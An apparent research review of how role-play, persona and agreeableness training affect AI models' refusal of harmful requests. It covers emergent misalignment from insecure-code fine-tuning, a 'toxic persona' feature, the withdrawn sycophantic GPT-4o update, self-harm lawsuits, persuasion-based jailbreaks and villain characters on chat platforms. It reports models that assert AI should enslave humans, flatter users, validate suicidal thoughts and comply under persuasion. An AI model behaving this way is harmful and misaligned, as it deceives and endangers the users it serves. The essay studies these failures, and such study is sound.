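A company that runs a role-playing game may want a frightening villain who still won't explain how to commit a crime. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a conflict between these goals in *The Rise of Darkness*. They labelled 21 of the RoleBench characters as villains, including Hannibal Lecter and the computer HAL 9000, and trained Llama-3-8B on sets of 25,458 dialogues in which the villains' share ranged from none to half. As that share rose, the model reproduced characters' knowledge and style better, but its scores on questions about offensiveness and bias fell steadily.

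The questions were multiple-choice, so the experiment didn't measure refusal. Tang and colleagues also chose the villains for their potential to produce biased or harmful content, which makes part of the result unsurprising.

The conflict between safety and role-play quality can be reduced, however. Tang and colleagues trained models to write target scores for both before each reply, then added training on especially risky exchanges. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this raised Llama's average safety score from 0.55 to 0.65 and its role-play score from 0.59 to 0.63. In a larger Mistral model, safety improved but role-play got slightly worse.

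Zhao and colleagues reduced the loss of refusal by finding the riskiest training examples. For each prompt x and reply y, they compared the probability of the reply under three versions of the model:

s_role = log [π_role(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

s_unsafe = log [π_unsafe(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Here π_ref is the original model, π_role is the same model told to play the character, and π_unsafe is the model told to play the character and disregard moral and legal limits. An example counts as risky if s_unsafe is greater than s_role. During fine-tuning, a penalty keeps the model's predictions on risky examples close to those of the original model.

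With this penalty, Llama refused 92.5 per cent of AdvBench requests, compared with 76.4 per cent after ordinary role-play training, and its role-play score did not fall. When the penalty was applied to randomly chosen examples, Llama still refused 87.3 per cent. About two thirds of the benefit therefore came from keeping the model close to its original behaviour, regardless of which examples were used. This suggests that much of the damage comes from general drift rather than from training on villainous characters.

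The selection method doesn't isolate rule rejection either. The instructions for π_unsafe also describe the character as flattering, disrespectful and dishonest, which mixes parts of the obliging and defiant explanations. Zhao and colleagues inspected the examples flagged for Gaston and found them more abrasive and exaggerated than the rest. The examples flagged for Hawking showed less of his character.

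### Hostile models that still refuse

Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow task. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The trained model gave malicious answers to 20 per cent of a set of harmless questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. It asserted, for example, that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no malicious answers.

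Betley and colleagues compared the insecure-code models with models they had fine-tuned directly to stop refusing. The insecure-code models usually still refused explicit harmful requests, while the others complied but did not become broadly hostile.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, supports the second half of this contrast. It tested a "helpful-only" GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained to answer every query, without any refusal training. The model gave misaligned answers 7 per cent of the time, but only in a few narrow areas; for example, it suggested suicide to a vulnerable user. *Behind Harmful Compliance* (Kabir and Tiganj, 2026) likewise found that some models trained directly to comply still judged the requests harmful.

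Some numerical evidence also suggests that misaligned models keep refusing harmful requests. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), deliberately misaligned models averaged 0.003 on StrongREJECT, which means almost no harmful compliance on the benchmark's usual scale. But the paper describes low scores as safe in a figure caption and as unsafe in the main text.

The split may depend on whom the training teaches the model to harm. In the insecure-code data, the victim is the user, who asked for working code. When Betley and colleagues used the same code but had the user ask for the flaws, for instance to teach a class, the broad misalignment did not appear. They suggest that the assistant's apparent intent matters more than the code itself. Training a model to harm its users need not make it more willing to help them harm other people, since a model that is hostile to users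 can also refuse their requests.

A simpler explanation is that the coding data contains no harmful requests, so it doesn't directly train the model to stop refusing them. This can't be the full explanation, because RoleBench lowered refusal even though it wasn't written to teach compliance with harmful requests either. However, role-play training replaces the assistant's usual manner with another character's in every reply, while insecure code changes only the content of programs.

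Model size may also contribute. According to the supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, the effect is almost absent in GPT-4o-mini and stronger in GPT-4.1 than in GPT-4o. Zhao and colleagues tested no model larger than 9 billion parameters. The results for the two kinds of training therefore come mostly from very different models.

Betley and colleagues had GPT-4o score each answer from 0 to 100 for agreement with human values, and counted those below 30 as misaligned. GPT-4o labelled refusals separately. The questions were harmless and a well-behaved model had no need to refuse them, so the misalignment rate should not be read as an attack success rate.

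### The toxic persona feature

Wang and colleagues looked for the internal change behind emergent misalignment. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into features, to compare GPT-4o before and after training on bad advice about subjects such as health and car repair. They picked out the 1,000 of the 2.1 million features whose activation had risen most, then steered the model with each one.

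The feature that most strongly controls misalignment is most active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters, so Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. They propose that GPT-4o learned such characters from its original training text. Because a character like this would give bad advice, strengthening it helps the model fit the bad-advice data, but also strengthens the character's other traits.

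This is good evidence that narrow training can act through something like a character. It also shows that a "bad" character has separable parts. Steering with the toxic persona feature made the model recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase factual errors, while a feature for sarcasm and satire could cause factual errors.

The toxic persona feature is also highly active on jailbreak prompts that ask a model to adopt a persona, which suggests a link to harmful compliance. But those prompts often describe an unscrupulous character, and the feature may simply be responding to that description. Researchers could test whether the feature causes compliance by subtracting it during such an attack and checking whether the model refuses again.

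In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in four open models. Misalignment training strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features related to safety and to the assistant's identity. They searched a million web documents for the source of the harmful features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. The insecure-code models continued to refuse, although weaker safety features might be expected to reduce refusal.

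These findings could be compatible if the hostile character stays mostly hidden until a prompt triggers it. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B on replies written by an evil, a sycophantic or a hallucinating character to the same questions about health, careers and car maintenance. Training on the evil character's replies produced much more misalignment than training on ordinary incorrect advice, with almost no loss of general knowledge. Prompts that matched the trained character but contained no open request for unsafe behaviour made jailbreaks substantially more successful.

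Su and colleagues' design comes close to directly comparing the obliging and defiant routes to harmful compliance, since the sycophantic and evil models were trained on the same questions. The models expressed sycophancy more strongly than evil, perhaps because safety training suppresses malice more than deference. But the main analysis focuses on the evil character, and how strongly a model expresses a trait does not measure how often it grants harmful requests.

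### Rudeness without malice

Fine-tuning on profanity comes closest to testing rudeness alone. The forum post *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code* reports that this also produces a misaligned persona, though a different one from that produced by insecure code. In a preliminary follow-up, megasilverfist compared directions inside the trained models and found at least two distinct clusters.

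Model judges may overstate the harm that profanity training does. In the first post, models gave profane replies lower scores even when told to rate only the content.

### What each dataset trains

The table classifies the training data by what it mainly teaches. These classifications are judgements based on descriptions of the data, since none of the experiments measured all three qualities separately. The table includes *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2026), which built training data from questionnaires about narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism. Psychopathy scores rose most, possibly because they had started lowest.

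| Training data | Rudeness | Indifference to harm | Rule rejection | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freddy Krueger and Gaston | Yes | Yes | Partly | Large fall in explicit refusal |
| Mixed villain dialogue | Yes | Yes | Yes | Worse answers about offensiveness and bias |
| Insecure code | No | Yes, towards the user | Only of good coding practice | Broad hostility, but refusal typically remains |
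| Bad advice | No | Yes, towards the user | No | Broad hostility and a stronger toxic persona feature |
| Evil character | Partly | Yes | Partly | Broad hostility and more successful jailbreaks |
| Dark Triad traits | Partly | Yes | Partly | More antisocial behaviour |
| Profanity | Yes | No | Only of polite speech | A different misaligned persona |
| Direct training to comply | No | Partly | In effect, without a rebellious tone | Harmful requests granted, without broad hostility |

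No model in the table was trained on a character who rejects rules but cares about other people, such as an outlaw who robs the rich to feed the poor. Dr. Frank-N-Furter from *The Rocky Horror Picture Show*, whom Zhao and colleagues describe as subverting traditional morality, comes closest to open rebellion among their ten characters. But he also belongs to their negative group, so his refusal rate couldn't be used to separate the effect of rebellion from that of indifference to others.

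Most of these datasets also contain behaviour far more extreme than ordinary disagreeableness. The opposite of warmth training would be to fine-tune the assistant on blunt, sceptical or uncooperative dialogue and then test whether it refuses harmful requests. BIG5-CHAT, a collection of dialogues written to express high and low levels of each Big Five trait, could supply the data, but no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have used its low-agreeableness dialogues this way. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning* made the user disagreeable rather than the assistant.

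The closest evidence comes from *Persona Cartography*, which found that Llama complied with harmful requests more often as it became less agreeable. This may be because it became less altruistic, rather than blunter or harder to persuade.

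## Evidence from deployed assistants and character platforms

In 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of ChatGPT that was too eager to please. The episode suggests that training on users' approval can make a model defer to them, but it is weak evidence that deference leads a model to help people hurt others. On character platforms, where people can chat with villains as well as friends, villains gave more unsafe replies.

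### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and started to withdraw it four days later. The company's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described the replies as "overly supportive but disingenuous" and blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Its second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed within days and added that the model had validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

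In the last stage of training, several reward signals score a model's replies, and the kinds of reply that score highly become more likely. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Let p be a reply's score on the main signal, u its score for user approval and w the weight on approval:

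reward = (1 − w)p + wu

Suppose a frank reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has a weight of 0.1 in the reward and the main signal has a weight of 0.9, the frank reply gets the higher reward, 0.76 to 0.63. If the weights are 0.4 and 0.6, the flattering reply gets the higher reward, 0.72 to 0.64. Training can therefore favour flattery even if nobody meant to reward it.

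OpenAI's pre-launch tests did not include one for sycophancy. Automated evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, as one would expect with a flattering model. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway.

The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, and OpenAI doesn't report that the update failed them. Neither account gives a refusal rate. The updated model may have refused to write a fraudulent letter as reliably as the previous version did, just as the warm models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained kept refusing plainly harmful requests.

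The cause of the sycophancy is also uncertain. The update combined changes to user feedback, memory and the freshness of the data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. Retraining the model with only the approval signal removed would test that explanation.

### Lawsuits over self-harm

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI. According to Edelson PC (2026), the law firm that filed the suit, the complaint alleges that GPT-4o made him psychologically dependent, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. A California court coordinated twelve cases against the company in February 2026. The allegations, summarised in National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), include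 reinforcing delusions and giving people information about how to harm themselves.

By 1 December 2026 the coordinated group had grown to 33 cases, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The plaintiffs dispute OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product, a classification that would shield the company from the stricter standards of product liability law. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes separate suits that eight state attorneys general filed in October. The states cite sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI manipulates users to keep them engaged.

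Even if the courts accept these allegations, agreeableness may not have been the cause. Raine died about two weeks before OpenAI released the update it later withdrew, so that update can't have contributed to his death, although earlier versions of GPT-4o may have been similarly agreeable. The states also blame safeguards that are easy to get around and too little testing before release. The complaint about a 15-year-old who died in April 2026 describes a chatbot that acted as a philosophy mentor and romanticised death, which goes beyond eagerness to please.

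Lawsuits also come from conversations that ended badly. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users when OpenAI withdrew the update, so some deaths would follow conversations with any version of it. To estimate the effect of an accommodating manner, researchers would need to know how often similar users came to harm after talking to a firmer version.

In these cases the user is the person at risk, so caring for him sometimes means resisting what he says he wants. If the allegations are accurate, the chatbot gave in when it should have been firm for his sake.

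### Persuasion principles

In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested seven principles of human persuasion, one at a time, to see whether they would make GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, do things it normally refuses to do. Across 28,000 conversations, they asked the model either to insult the user or to explain how to make a restricted substance. They compared each persuasive message with a similar one without the persuasion. The model complied 33.3 per cent of the time with the plain messages and 72.0 per cent with the persuasive ones.

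Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) ran a larger follow-up, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, on three newer models that reason before they answer. Across 126,000 conversations about regulated substances, persuasion raised compliance from 35.3 to 51.3 per cent. The researchers had chosen substances for which the models sometimes complied and sometimes refused, so these rates don't describe harmful requests in general.

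The table shows how much each principle appeals to a wish to please, judging by the researchers' definitions, and how much it raised compliance in the follow-up.

| Principle | Basis of the appeal | Wish to please? | Rise in compliance (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liking | Warmth towards someone who offers praise or seems similar | Yes | 7 |
| Reciprocity | Returning a favour | Mostly | 7 |
| Unity | Loyalty to family or a shared group | Partly | 22 |
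| Authority | Deference to an expert or official | No, though it is a form of yielding | 10 |
| Commitment | Consistency with an earlier action | No | 36 |
| Social proof | Doing what others do | No | 19 |
| Scarcity | Limited time or supply | No | 9 |

Liking and reciprocity, which appeal most clearly to a wish to please, had the smallest effects. Meincke and colleagues warn against ranking the principles, because the results depended heavily on how each one was worded. But a wish to please is unlikely to be the whole explanation if commitment and social proof also work. With commitment, the model first complies with a milder request and may then just continue the pattern in its context, as Pihlakas and Dagohoy suspected of the models that kept pressing shock buttons.

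None of the seven principles appeals to contempt for rules, so these experiments can't compare the obliging and defiant routes. They also didn't vary the model's persona. Repeating them with agreeable and disagreeable personas would show whether agreeableness makes a model more responsive only to appeals to liking or to every kind of pressure.

The request for an insult is also an odd test of harmful compliance, because the only person the insult could hurt is the one who asked for it. A model could refuse because an insult is impolite, or comply because the user wants one.

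### Villains and friends on character platforms

In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok, which was designed to be irreverent, wrote antisemitic posts. A single incident like this is weak evidence about whether defiant personas lead to harmful output, just as one lawsuit is weak evidence about whether obliging personas do. A survey of many characters is more useful.

In *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms*, Wei, Zhang and Tyson (2025) tested 16 platforms where users create characters for other people to chat with. They selected the 100 most popular characters on each platform and 100 others at random, and asked each character 50 questions from a set of 5,000 covering 16 kinds of harm. An automatic judge marked an average of 65.1 per cent of the replies unsafe, compared with 17.7 per cent for ten general-purpose models. The unsafe rate ranged from just under 39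 per cent to 80 per cent across the platforms, and was below 25 per cent for every general-purpose model.

To compare characters across platforms, Wei and colleagues subtracted each platform's unsafe rate from the unsafe rates of its characters. The table gives the average differences in percentage points.

| Feature | Less safe than the platform average | Safer than the platform average |
|---|---|---|
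| Role | Villain or member of a criminal group: above +15 | Conventional professions and figures of authority |
| Relationship to the user | Enemy: +8.2; paramour: +7.2 | Friend: −4.2; acquaintance: −4.7 |
| Attitude to the user | Dislikes the user: +5.0 | Likes the user: −1.9 |
| Temperament | Cruel, vain or corrupt: about +13 | Humble, optimistic or diplomatic: about −10 |

Villainous characters were less safe than friendly ones, as the defiant route predicts. Characters who liked the user were slightly safer than neutral ones, which is the opposite of what the obliging route predicts. Paramours, who have reason to please the user, were an exception and were less safe than average. Many of them may be adult-content characters, which had higher unsafe rates on every platform that labels such characters.

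The platform affected safety more than the character did. The gap between cruel and humble characters was about 23 points, but the average platform was 47 points worse than the general-purpose models. A humble character on an average platform would still give unsafe replies to about 55 per cent of the questions, three times the rate for a general-purpose model. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning or prompting for role-play may have made the platforms less safe. That would fit the idea that any shift away from the default assistant weakens refusal, but some platforms may also have started with less safe models.

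These are correlations among characters that users invented, and a villain may differ from a friend in much more than temperament. The table also picks out the extremes from long lists of roles, relationships and personality traits, which tends to exaggerate the differences. A single character's score is especially unreliable. With 50 questions and a true unsafe rate of 65 per cent, the standard error is

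√(0.65 × 0.35 / 50) ≈ 0.07

so two identical characters could easily score 10 points apart.

Rudeness may account for some of the villains' unsafe replies. On the platforms, 7.7 per cent of unsafe replies were toxic responses to questions about other kinds of harm, compared with 3.2 per cent for the general-purpose models. That share is too small to explain the platforms' high rates, but it could be larger among villains. Refusals made up a smaller share of safe replies on the platforms than among the general-purpose models.

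The researchers started a new chat for every question, so no user pressured an obliging character with flattery, arguments or a sad story. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) describes a test with longer conversations, including some with two neutral Character.ai companions, a boyfriend and a girlfriend. Their replies were harmful 35.7 per cent of the time. Characters can therefore respond harmfully without being villains, but openly toxic characters were deliberately left out of this test, so it can't show whether they are worse than neutral ones.

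### What developers ask for

Developers now describe the character they want in some detail. OpenAI says it designed ChatGPT's default personality to be useful, supportive and respectful. Its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy. Under the spec, a model that won't do all or part of a task should make that clear, and should not present a weaker answer as its best.

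In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic says it wants Claude to be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic". It also wants Claude to care about the people it talks to and the people its actions affect. Claude should say openly when it is declining a request, but it need not always give its reasons.

Microsoft's draft code of conduct for AI ranks human control above finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Under the draft, a model must fail a task if the only alternative is to work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

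Together, these aims come close to the caring and firm character, which an agreeableness score can't identify. The table compares this character with a flatterer, scoring each agreeableness facet +1 for high, 0 for middling and −1 for low. The scores are judgements, and "compliance" here means the agreeableness facet.

| Facet | Caring and firm assistant | Flatterer |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0 | +1 |
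| Straightforwardness | +1 | −1 |
| Altruism | +1 | 0 |
| Compliance | −1 | +1 |
| Modesty | 0 | +1 |
| Tender-mindedness | +1 | 0 |
| Total | +2 | +2 |

The assistant that developers describe and the flatterer are equally agreeable, but the assistant would decline to write a letter that cheats an elderly neighbour, while the flatterer might well write it. Raising or lowering all six facets of agreeableness together would not turn the flatterer into that assistant.

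How firmly a model should resist pressure also depends on who is applying it. Anthropic and Microsoft want their models to resist users who push for something harmful, but to accept correction or shutdown from the people responsible for them. A model that was generally rebellious or generally submissive would fail one of these requirements.

Discouraging a behaviour in a written specification doesn't guarantee that a model will avoid it. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the company released its sycophantic April 2025 update. OpenAI has since promised to treat personality problems as a reason to block a launch.
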